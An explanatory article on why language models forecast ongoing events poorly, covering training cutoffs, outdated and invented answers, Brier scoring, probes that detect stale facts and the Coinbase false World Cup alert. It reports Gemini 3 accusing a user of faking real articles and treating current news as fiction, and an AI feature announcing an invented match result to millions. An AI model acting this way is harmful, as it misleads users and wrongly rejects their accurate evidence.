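# How language models forecast ongoing events without current information

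## What it means to forecast an event already under way

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It gets this ability, and nearly all of its factual knowledge, from training, in which its developer runs a vast collection of writing through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Users often ask them about events already under way, such as which of the remaining teams will win a tournament, who will win an election three weeks off, or whether a share will end the week above today's price.

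When an event is already under way, part of its outcome is settled. Two years before a World Cup, a forecaster can only compare the national teams. By the quarter-finals of the 2026 tournament, 40 of the 48 teams were out, and a forecast that still gave any of those 40 a chance of winning was mistaken. A person who follows the news picks up such facts without effort, but a language model does not, because of how developers build it.

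### Where a model's knowledge stops

A language model's internal numbers stop changing when training ends. The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. It usually falls months before the public can use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a cutoff of October 2023. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) uses this example and explains that retraining takes a great deal of computing, can damage what the model learned before, and requires developers to filter harmful or false material out of the new data. A year after its release, a model with a gap like GPT-4o's is more than a year and a half behind the news. Even the cutoff date is approximate. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the developer's stated cutoff as January 2025 and the cutoff given in the model's own output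 as April 2024.

A model also has no clock to track how long ago its training ended, so unless it is given the date, it can only infer the year from its training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions gave a year within one year of the end of their training data. That answer does not change as time passes.

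Unless a model is trained further, later news can reach it only through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The user may include the news in the question, or the company behind the chatbot may put it in standing instructions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, when the model's own knowledge ended in November 2024. Software around the model may also run a web search and copy the results into the prompt. None of this changes the model itself, so if the next user asks the same question without the same help, the answer will again be based only on what the model learned before its cutoff.

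### Date, state of play and judgement

A forecaster of an ongoing event needs to know today's date and the *state of play*, meaning the facts of the event when the question is asked, such as who is still competing, the score, the latest polls or the current price. It also needs to judge what follows from those facts. A model can get any one of these wrong even if it gets the others right.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put thousands of questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. When asked about recent stories concerning Joe Biden, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had no web search, once replied that it was "still early in the election cycle". This was false throughout the study, which began 15 weeks before the vote. The same reply discussed Biden's chances of reelection,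 although he had left the race two days before the study began. Including the current date in the prompt would have exposed the first error but not the second.

A forecaster who knows the date can infer some of the missing facts. After 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without search, still gave answers like "it's not confirmed that Harris and Trump will be the nominees". Kamala Harris had held the Democratic nomination since 5 August. Anyone who knew it was September of an election year could have worked out that the parties had chosen their candidates, though not who they were.

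On 5 July, during the 2026 World Cup, an AI news feature in the prediction-market app of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sent an alert that Norway had beaten Brazil 3–2. (On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.) The match had not started. Coinbase's own market page showed a weather delay at the time, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn't Started* (2026). Norway then won 2–1, so the alert would have been right as a forecast of the winner, but it reported a result that did not exist. If someone had used the alert to forecast Norway's next match before the real result was known, their forecast would have rested on a false *premise*, a statement about the state of play that the forecast takes for granted.

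A model can have all the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose a share stands at $98 on Monday evening, and the question is whether it will close above $100 on Friday. Its price typically moves by about 2% a day in either direction. Over four trading days the typical move is about 4%, because independent daily moves partly cancel and their combined size grows with the square root of the number of days. The share needs to rise by about 2%, half the typical four-day move, so the chance that it closes above $100 is roughly 30%. A model might have the right date and price and still answer 90% because the share has risen three days running.

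Suppose a second model reasons correctly but uses an old price of $120 from its training data. The share would have to fall by about four typical moves to end below $100, so the same arithmetic that gave 30% now gives near certainty. The old price has made the forecast more confident, and nothing in the reasoning looks wrong.

Failures of judgement are harder to isolate, since a bad forecast usually has several causes. A preprint described by Futurism may offer an example. In it, AI models predicted the outcome of 3- to 15-minute stretches of play within football matches. The best model was right 43% of the time, compared with 58.9% for humans. Fresh news would hardly help with predicting the next few minutes of a match, so the models probably fell short in reading the play or in judging what would follow from it.

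### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a percentage between 0% and 100%. If exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the percentages add up to 100%. The sports-data company Opta made such forecasts during the World Cup by simulating the tournament 25,000 times at each stage. PYMNTS reported that, as of 9 July, Opta gave France a 27.3% chance of the title, Spain 21.3%, Argentina 17.3%, England 16.5% and Norway 6.6%, which left 11% for the other three quarter-finalists. France was the favourite, but another team won in nearly three out of four simulations. Brazil had already been eliminated, so its chance was zero. A forecaster who did not know that would have given Brazil some chance, leaving less for the teams still playing.

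No single result can show that 27.3% was the right number. What one can do is score many forecasts and take the average, and the usual tool is the *Brier score*. For a yes/no question, let p be the probability given to "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared gap:

(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a team a 70% chance of advancing and it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the team is eliminated, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. The scale runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer.

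Many questions have more than two outcomes. A football match can end after 90 minutes in a home win, a draw or an away win, and the forecast then consists of three probabilities. The score for such a question is the sum of the squared gaps over all the outcomes:

(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + (p₃ − y₃)²

Here y is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A forecast of 50% for a home win, 30% for a draw and 20% for an away win scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if the home team wins and 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.98 if the away team wins. An uninformed guess of one third for each outcome always scores 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, and the worst possible score is 2. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) uses this summed version to grade seven language models on all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup.

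Scores on the two scales cannot be compared. An average of 0.30 on yes/no questions is worse than answering 50% every time, while an average of 0.30 on three-way match results, with the summed version, is far better than guessing. Even a single yes/no forecast scores twice as much under the summed formula, which counts the gap once for "yes" and once for "no". An uninformed guess also scores higher as the number of outcomes grows. With n equally likely outcomes it scores 1 − 1/n, so giving each of the 48 teams at the World Cup an equal chance scores about 0.98. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used and what a guess would have scored. Other measures are also in use. The log score penalizes confident misses more heavily, and calibration measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

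### With or without search, before or after the result

In *closed-book* forecasting the model has only its own knowledge and the prompt, while in *open-book* forecasting it can also search the web. Schröder and colleagues ran both on every match. Even their closed-book prompts included current information, because each one gave the competition, the stage, the two teams and the kickoff time. A model told which two teams are in a semi-final can infer that both are still in the competition, and it can infer the approximate date from the kickoff time. A user who types only "who will win the World Cup?" into a chatbot without search gives the model much less information.

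Tests also differ in whether the outcome exists when the forecast is made. In a *prospective test*, researchers record forecasts before the outcome exists. A *backtest* uses events already decided, and the forecaster is meant to use only what was known at some earlier date. Paleka and colleagues call the prospective test the gold standard but note that it can take months or years, whereas researchers can score a backtest at once. However, a backtest risks *leakage*, when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. It could come from a web page updated later, or from training data that runs past the stated cutoff, which developers publish as guidance for users, not as a guarantee.

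Leakage and stale knowledge are easy to confuse because both put facts from the wrong time into a forecast. Stale knowledge, where old facts pass for current ones, generally makes a live forecast worse. Leakage lets later facts into a backtest, which generally makes the forecast look better than it was. A model could therefore score very well on last year's elections and badly on this year's with no change in its judgement.

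### What people do with the answers

People do ask chatbots for such forecasts, and some have money at stake. Fabunmi (2026), in *World Cup 2026*, describes chatbots as the new source of tournament predictions, successors to Paul the Octopus, who was once famous for picking winners. By 22 June, less than two weeks into the tournament, bets on World Cup prediction markets had reached $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2026). One trader bet just under $300,000 that Portugal would fail to beat Congo and profited by nearly $1 million. Fortune does not suggest that a chatbot advised that bet, but the sums suggest how much a false score could cost someone who trades on it. An AI-written entry in an OECD incident monitor, *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* (2026), cites this danger in classing the Norway alert as an incident, though it names nobody who lost money.

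A wrong answer about an election can affect someone's vote. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI and Elections* by States United, a US organisation that works on elections. Estimates of how often chatbots' answers are wrong vary widely. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 news questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In early 2026, States United found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Its questions were narrower, mostly about voting procedure in three states, which may account for much of the difference.

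Neither result means a reader can spot the bad answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI as saying that the most professional-looking answers in its study, with the strongest-looking citations, were also "the most likely to contain buried factual errors". An answer with no false statements can also mislead a forecaster by leaving things out. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its replies. In Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and filing was still open, every written summary from either service was incomplete. A forecast based on such a list gives at least one declared candidate no chance of winning.

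## What date and what world a model assumes

A model's knowledge usually becomes sparse before the training cutoff its developer states, and at different dates for different subjects. People keep writing about an event for years, so text collected in June 2025 contains a great deal about the 2022 World Cup but only the first reports of events in May 2025. Such a collection also contains far more old text than its date suggests.

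### Why old text outweighs new

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date that a model's knowledge of a given source actually reflects. To find it for Wikipedia, they measured how well a model predicted the wording of 5,000 of the most edited articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. Articles change constantly, so the month a model predicts best shows which version dominated its training.

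Pythia, an older model with public training data, best matched Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy its developers had used. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched articles from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text predated 2023. Most of that text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. Even a 2023 snapshot of the archive holds many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software developers use to remove duplicates often misses versions of an article that differ only in their footnote numbers, so the old versions together outnumber the current one.

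Pythia did not have this problem because its developers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. A variant trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. News articles caused less trouble. For the models that Cheng and colleagues could test on *New York Times* stories, knowledge ended at about the stated cutoff, probably because newspapers rarely rewrite published stories. Editors revise a tournament favourite's Wikipedia page after every match, so it is closer to the worst case.

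### Testing models on dated news

The method in *Dated Data* requires a model's internal probabilities, which most commercial developers do not provide, while *LLMLagBench* requires only the model's answers. Its researchers drew 1,713 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week, and kept only those that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly.

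| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff in the model's own output | Drops found by *LLMLagBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
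| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Many models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its stated cutoff is close to the second drop, but it declined to answer almost half the questions about events between the two drops. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such partial cutoffs reflect stages of training, with one large collection of data ending in early 2023 and smaller additions continuing later.

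That explanation may be right, but at least 11 models from nine developers have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies ended a training stage together. The questions may get harder around then, or a source that all the developers used may contain less material from then on. The later drops vary much more between models, so they are better evidence about each one.

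Models also differ in how they handle questions about the period after the last drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of them, which at least lets the user know to look elsewhere, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and got most of the rest wrong.

A model can also decline to give information it has. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping, China's president, in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting, which fits its October 2023 cutoff. When they added a sentence to its system prompt (the model's standing instructions) saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not announced until 8 November.

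Text from after the cutoff could have reached the model through users' ratings of answers, which developers may collect later than the main training data. But Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm this. The press was already discussing a November visit in October, so the model may have guessed the most likely date. *LLMLagBench* tested the same version of GPT-4o and found that it refused to answer 99% of questions about events after October 2023, so the result does not show whether the model lacked the knowledge or declined to share it.

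### Asking a model what year it is

A forecast also depends on which year the model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this in two ways. In one, they gave a model the opening words "In 1960 there", changed the year, and looked at which verb the model predicted next. The verb shows whether the model treats the year as past ("was" or "were") or as present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is the less likely choice.

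The verb-tense test covered 13 base models, which have been through the main training but not the fine-tuning on example conversations that makes an assistant. The year it implied was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The Wikipedia method from *Dated Data* missed the same dates by 2.71 years on average, which makes sense because it detects the most common text rather than the latest. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023, the verb tenses pointed to April 2023 and the Wikipedia articles to May 2019. A model can therefore assume a date close to the end of its training data while its facts are much older.

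The other way was to ask for the current year directly, using ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. Before fine-tuning, the small model OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, consistent with its verb tenses. The fine-tuning examples largely determine this answer. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the model answered 2223, and when they removed all examples containing years, it answered 2021.

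So a finished model gives about the same year however it is asked, until someone supplies a different date. The researchers tested system prompts of the form "The current year is ..." with every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B they had trained on such prompts correctly repeated the supplied year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% and never implied a present outside 2019–2030. Other models had the same problem to very different degrees, and larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the supplied year every time, but the tenses matched it in only 1.1% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B and in 53.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, the best result of any model tested.

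Other methods did no better at changing both the year a model states and the year its verb tense implies. Fine-tuning on shifted years changed the stated year every time but brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the model's internal numbers could bring the implied year to within six years of the target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The researchers traced the tense to a mechanism like the one models use to recall facts, but found no consistent mechanism behind the stated year.

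None of this measures forecasting, and the models in the prompting tests had at most 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Still, it shows that asking a model "what year is it?" is a poor way to check whether it takes the date into account, because it can repeat a date from its prompt without changing much else in what it writes.

### When the evidence comes from a later date

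Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried it through early access, and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy gave it articles, images and Wikipedia entries, it replied that they were fake and accused him of using AI to trick it. It listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the real Wikipedia entries and argued from tiny details that the thumbnails in his image search results were AI-generated too. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and conceded that he had been right. He thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt, so the session is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would have seen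 this.

A correct date in the system prompt did not prevent this, though. Alice Blair, who wrote *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, used Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news, with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google shows users, the model treated the date as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction, partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which the model did not recognise as real. The edits it returned showed no sign of these assumptions.

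Three months later, Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, described the same habit even when the model could search the web. He asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the US Department of War, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, though, it had said that the 2026 articles it found, which mentioned a second Trump term, looked like "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation, though both were real. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered in its reasoning whether he wanted a "future forecast" written as current news. Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after much wasted effort.

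These are a few users' examples from one model, chosen because they were odd, but the behaviour has a plausible cause. In text written before 2025, every passage set in 2026 is a prediction, a scenario or a story, so a model trained on that text has seen almost no true accounts of 2026. Blair attributes the behaviour to Google training the model too heavily on tests, so that it treats ordinary requests as tests too. Both explanations could be true, and the examples do not distinguish between them.

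### Knowing about a change and still answering from before it

Gemini's doubt was visible to anyone who opened its reasoning. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found that newer models gave outdated answers with no sign of doubt, even when they had learned the current ones. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all its districts. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models, in Vietnamese, which province a given ward belongs to, using wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name. They counted a model as having learned about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of these wards when the question began "after the 2025 reorganization".

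Twenty models passed:

- nine Claude models from Anthropic: Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Terra, GPT-6 and GPT-6-Luna
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Grok-4.7, Tencent's HY4 and Muse-Glimmer-30B

The models that fell short included Gemini-4-Argon, Mistral-Large-4, LongCat-2.0, four older Claude models and 25 of the 26 models the researchers ran locally, among them versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

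Without the opening phrase, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. GPT-5.5 named only the old province every time, even though it already had the current date on the service the researchers used. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 named only the new province about half the time. Claude Fable 5.1 usually named the old province and then mentioned the change.

Adding "as of" and a month and year after the reform to the question fixed much of this. Six models then named only the new province every time. The share of answers naming only the old province fell to 19% or less for all models except DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%).

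Giving the date outside the question helped far less. Phan and Nguyen tested this on a version of the question that left out the old province, so that a model could not copy it. With today's date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With reasoning on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did so in 70% to 78% of answers. When the "as of" date was in the question and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Offering a tool that looks up the date barely helped. With reasoning off, five of six models never called it, and GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions but still answered with the old province each time.

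Most of the models that lacked information about the reform gave the same answers with or without a date. Adding a date made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 about 20 percentage points less accurate on wards whose province had not changed, because they began placing some of these wards in a neighbouring province.

A question that names an abolished district could itself prompt an answer from the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards under their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly gave the new province first, so for them the old address in the question explains much of the effect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Phan and Nguyen suggest that older text about the provinces outweighs newer text, as in *Dated Data*, though they did not examine training data. Their results cover one reform in one language,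 and they designed the experiments on where to put the date after seeing the first results.

### How a wrong date changes a forecast

A wrong date can also keep a model from using current knowledge that it has. When the question included the old province, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only that province in 6% of answers under a neutral system prompt, and in at least 80% when the system prompt said that today was 1 January 2025. If a company leaves an old date in its system prompt, the model could fail to use current knowledge in a forecast in the same way.

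Even a model with correct facts needs the right date to work out how much time is left. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will leave office by 31 December 2026, and prime ministers leave at a rate of about 3% a month. At the start of December 2026, with the prime minister still in office, the chance is 3%. A model that assumes it is the start of January 2025 counts 24 months instead of one and gets 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. If the prime minister had already resigned in March 2026, the correct answer would be 100%.

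The opposite mistake is to treat current news as fiction. Suppose a search finds an accurate report that Brazil is out of the World Cup, but the model gives the report only a 70% chance of being real. If the model would otherwise have given Brazil a 15% chance of the title, it now gives Brazil 0.3 × 15%, or 4.5%, when the right figure is zero. Kaufman's examples suggest that Gemini usually ends up answering as if the reports were true, and in those cases the doubt only delays the answer.

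## How outdated and invented facts enter a forecast

A question about an ongoing event usually depends on facts it doesn't state. For example, "Who will win the first semi-final?", asked during the 2026 World Cup, presupposes that two particular teams have qualified. A model whose training ended in 2025 has no information about which teams those are unless a search or the prompt supplies it. But match previews in the training data nearly always name both teams, so the most likely reply also names two.

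A model asked which teams played in a 2026 World Cup semi-final may name teams from the last World Cup it has information about, such as Argentina and Croatia, who played the first semi-final in 2022. This is an *outdated answer*, one that was once true and no longer is. The model may instead produce a plausible pairing such as France against Brazil, which did not happen in 2026 because Brazil went out in the round of 16. This is a *confabulation*, an invented answer that was never true but is stated as fact.

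The model then assigns a probability, such as a 55% chance that France beats Brazil. That may be a sensible estimate for such a match. The mistake is in the premise, and readers cannot see it if the reply gives only "France, 55%".

A forecast of who will win the whole tournament can hide a premise in the same way. A team's chance of the title is

P(wins) = P(still in) × P(wins if still in)

Suppose a model's knowledge supports only a 60% chance that France reached the quarter-finals of a tournament, and France would have a 25% chance of winning the title if it did. The model should then forecast 0.6 × 25%, or 15%. If the model assumes that France reached the quarter-finals, it will forecast 25%. A model that has confirmed this would correctly give the same forecast, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether the model checked or assumed.

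Some questions give no hint that the answer depends on the date. *LLMLagBench* reports a test in which Llama 3.1 70B was asked whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, but the model applied older, less protective US standards and didn't warn that its information might be out of date. The answer would have looked to the user like advice about a blood test rather than a claim about which rules were in force.

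### Outdated and invented answers

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sort wrong answers by comparing them with a dated record of who held a position. In their example, A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onward. Someone asks a model who coaches the team in 2026. What an answer reveals depends on the model's training cutoff:

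| Model's answer | Cutoff in 2022 | Cutoff in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outdated: A had already left by the cutoff ("stale recall") | Outdated, although C was already coach at the cutoff ("anachronism") |
| B | Outdated: B was coach at the cutoff ("obsolete-current") | Outdated, although C was already coach at the cutoff ("anachronism") |
| C | Correct, though C took over after the cutoff | Correct ("stable-correct") |
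| D, who never coached the team | "Confabulation" | Wrong, but outside the five named categories |

Llama 2 7B has a training cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, the governor at its cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, instead of Luis Enrique. A user who knows the cutoff could have predicted the Wolf answer, but the Tuchel answer is harder to foresee because it was already out of date when the training data ended. The Tuchel answer fits the finding in *Dated Data* that old text can outweigh new text.

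The model also named Bilić as the 2026 coach of NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian club, when the coach was Jelavić. Elbadry and colleagues class this as a confabulation because Bilić does not appear in the club's record. But the model may have confused the club with Lokomotiv Moscow, which Slaven Bilić once coached. An answer can also fail to match because the record is incomplete or spells a name differently, so an answer classed as a confabulation is not necessarily invented.

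Outdated answers are usually easier for a forecaster to correct than invented ones. The forecaster can confirm in an old newspaper that Wolf was governor and learn from a newer one when he left office. If a model invents a match, the forecaster will find no report of it, but that is weaker evidence of an error than a later report that contradicts an outdated answer.

### Why a confident answer can still be outdated

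Elbadry and colleagues tested whether models are less confident about outdated facts, which would let a user or developer look up only the doubtful ones. They used 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left positions. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The researchers put the questions to six small models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and counted a fact as changed if Wikidata's answer in April 2026 differed from its answer at the model's cutoff.

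They then trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces an answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total predicts that the fact has changed since the cutoff. The researchers set the weights using 80% of the facts and tested the probe on the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorising which facts had changed. They also used only questions about years after the cutoff year, because otherwise the probe could have done well just by distinguishing questions about 2025 from questions about 2012.

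The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Eleven methods based on signs of confidence, consistency or truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to random guessing.

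The comparison shows that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact is still current. It does not show that the other methods fail at their intended purpose, because they were designed to find wrong or uncertain answers, and only the probe was trained on which facts had changed. One of the measures, entropy, is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible words. Of the answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer, meaning the model was more confident in them.

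A formula that makes no use of the model at all did better than any of the confidence measures. It estimates the chance that a fact has changed from how often it changed in the past:

1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since. If a club replaces its coach every two years on average, ρ is 0.5, and three years after the cutoff the chance of at least one change is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. For a company that changes owner every 20 years, the chance is about 14%. This formula had an AUROC of 0.71 on questions about facts with at least one earlier change, which made up 92% of all questions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.905 on the same questions, so it was detecting more than how often a fact tends to change.

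It is less clear what else the probe detects. A model cannot contain news from after its cutoff, but its training data may show that a term was about to end or that a coach was in trouble. The probe did better on facts that appear often with dates in a large public collection of training text (0.945 for the top quarter, 0.782 for the bottom quarter), which fits this explanation without proving it. In another test, the researchers asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had a separately trained probe, so part of the difference may come from the probes.

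A second probe used the models' hidden states to separate outdated answers, which named someone who had left before the cutoff, from invented ones, which matched nobody in the record. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the two kinds of answer look much the same in the text. The researchers also traced how each layer of a model contributed to the answer and found very similar patterns for outdated and invented names, with an average correlation of 0.94.

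Developers could use the probe to decide which answers to check. In a simulation where only 20% of answers could be looked up, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated ones. The formula based on past changes caught 49% and entropy 45%, while choosing at random would catch about 20%. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer.

Users of commercial chatbots cannot do any of this because they have no access to the hidden states. All six models tested are now old, and the largest had nine billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading models. The facts also changed more slowly than those in most live forecasts. Elbadry and colleagues kept only years in which one person or organisation held the position throughout, which excludes the year a coach was sacked. The probe did carry over to new kinds of facts, with an average AUROC of 0.82 when trained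 on 17 of the 18 kinds and tested on the remaining one. It has not been tested on facts that change within hours, such as a score or a tournament bracket.

### The Coinbase alert

An invented fact can reach people with money at stake. Before Norway and Brazil kicked off, Coinbase sent an alert saying Norway had won 3–2. The alert came from Trends, a feature that shows AI-written news summaries beside live market data. PYMNTS, citing CNET, reported that it went to millions of users. Screenshots were spreading on X within hours.

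Erling Haaland scored both of Norway's goals in the 2–1 win that followed. According to PYMNTS, the AI had correctly picked both the scorer and the winner. Max Branzburg, Coinbase's head of consumer products, wrote on X that the company had fixed the error and updated its systems but still needed to "tune" them for such problems.

The remarks PYMNTS quotes do not explain what went wrong. The OECD monitor's AI-written entry calls the error a hallucination but cites no technical explanation. The system may have invented the score, or it may have misread a preview that predicted 3–2 or an account of a simulated match. Each cause would need a different fix, and the alert alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

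Trusting the alert would have been a mistake even though it named the right winner. Suppose a contract paying $1 if Norway won was trading at 35 cents before kickoff, and that 35% was a fair estimate. Someone who believed the match was over would have been happy to pay 90 cents. On average, that buyer would get back 35 cents and lose 55. Because Norway won, the buyer would have made 10 cents, but only by luck. A buyer who relied on the alert's score and bet on four or more goals would have lost, because the real match had three.

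Scoring the forecast for a single match does not expose the problem either. If the alert is treated as a 100% forecast of a Norway win, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest forecast of 35% gets (0.35 − 1)², or about 0.42. A system that invented results would score badly over many matches, but a single lucky guess looks like excellent forecasting. To catch the error on the day, someone had to check the premise, for instance against the delay shown on Coinbase's market page.

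### When the user supplies the false premise

Sometimes the question itself contains the false fact. Suppose a user misremembers the result and asks on 6 July, "Now that Brazil have beaten Norway, what are their chances in the quarter-final?" A model without search cannot check the result. It might answer 50%, which would be reasonable if Brazil had won, but Brazil will not play in the quarter-final. Stating the false result in the question makes the model more likely to accept it, much as naming an abolished Vietnamese district led models to answer based on the old administrative map.

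Tests have included such questions since at least FreshQA, a 2023 set of questions about changing facts. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over 14 days in February 2026, drawn from each day's BBC News reports in six regional services. The chatbots included GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 3. The best answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though the events had been in the news for only hours. In Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the team reports that reliability dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

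The same chatbots also scored 11–13% lower when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A list includes the right answer, so a model only has to recognise it. A forecasting question that lists the remaining teams helps in a similar way.

Training models to distrust their users would not solve this, because they would also reject true premises. In spring 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Google's Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but Gemini replied that no astronauts had been stuck and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer. Gemini 3 similarly tends to treat real news as fiction. A user who asked Gemini when the astronauts would fly again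 would have got no useful forecast.

### Outdated facts in assistants that cite sources

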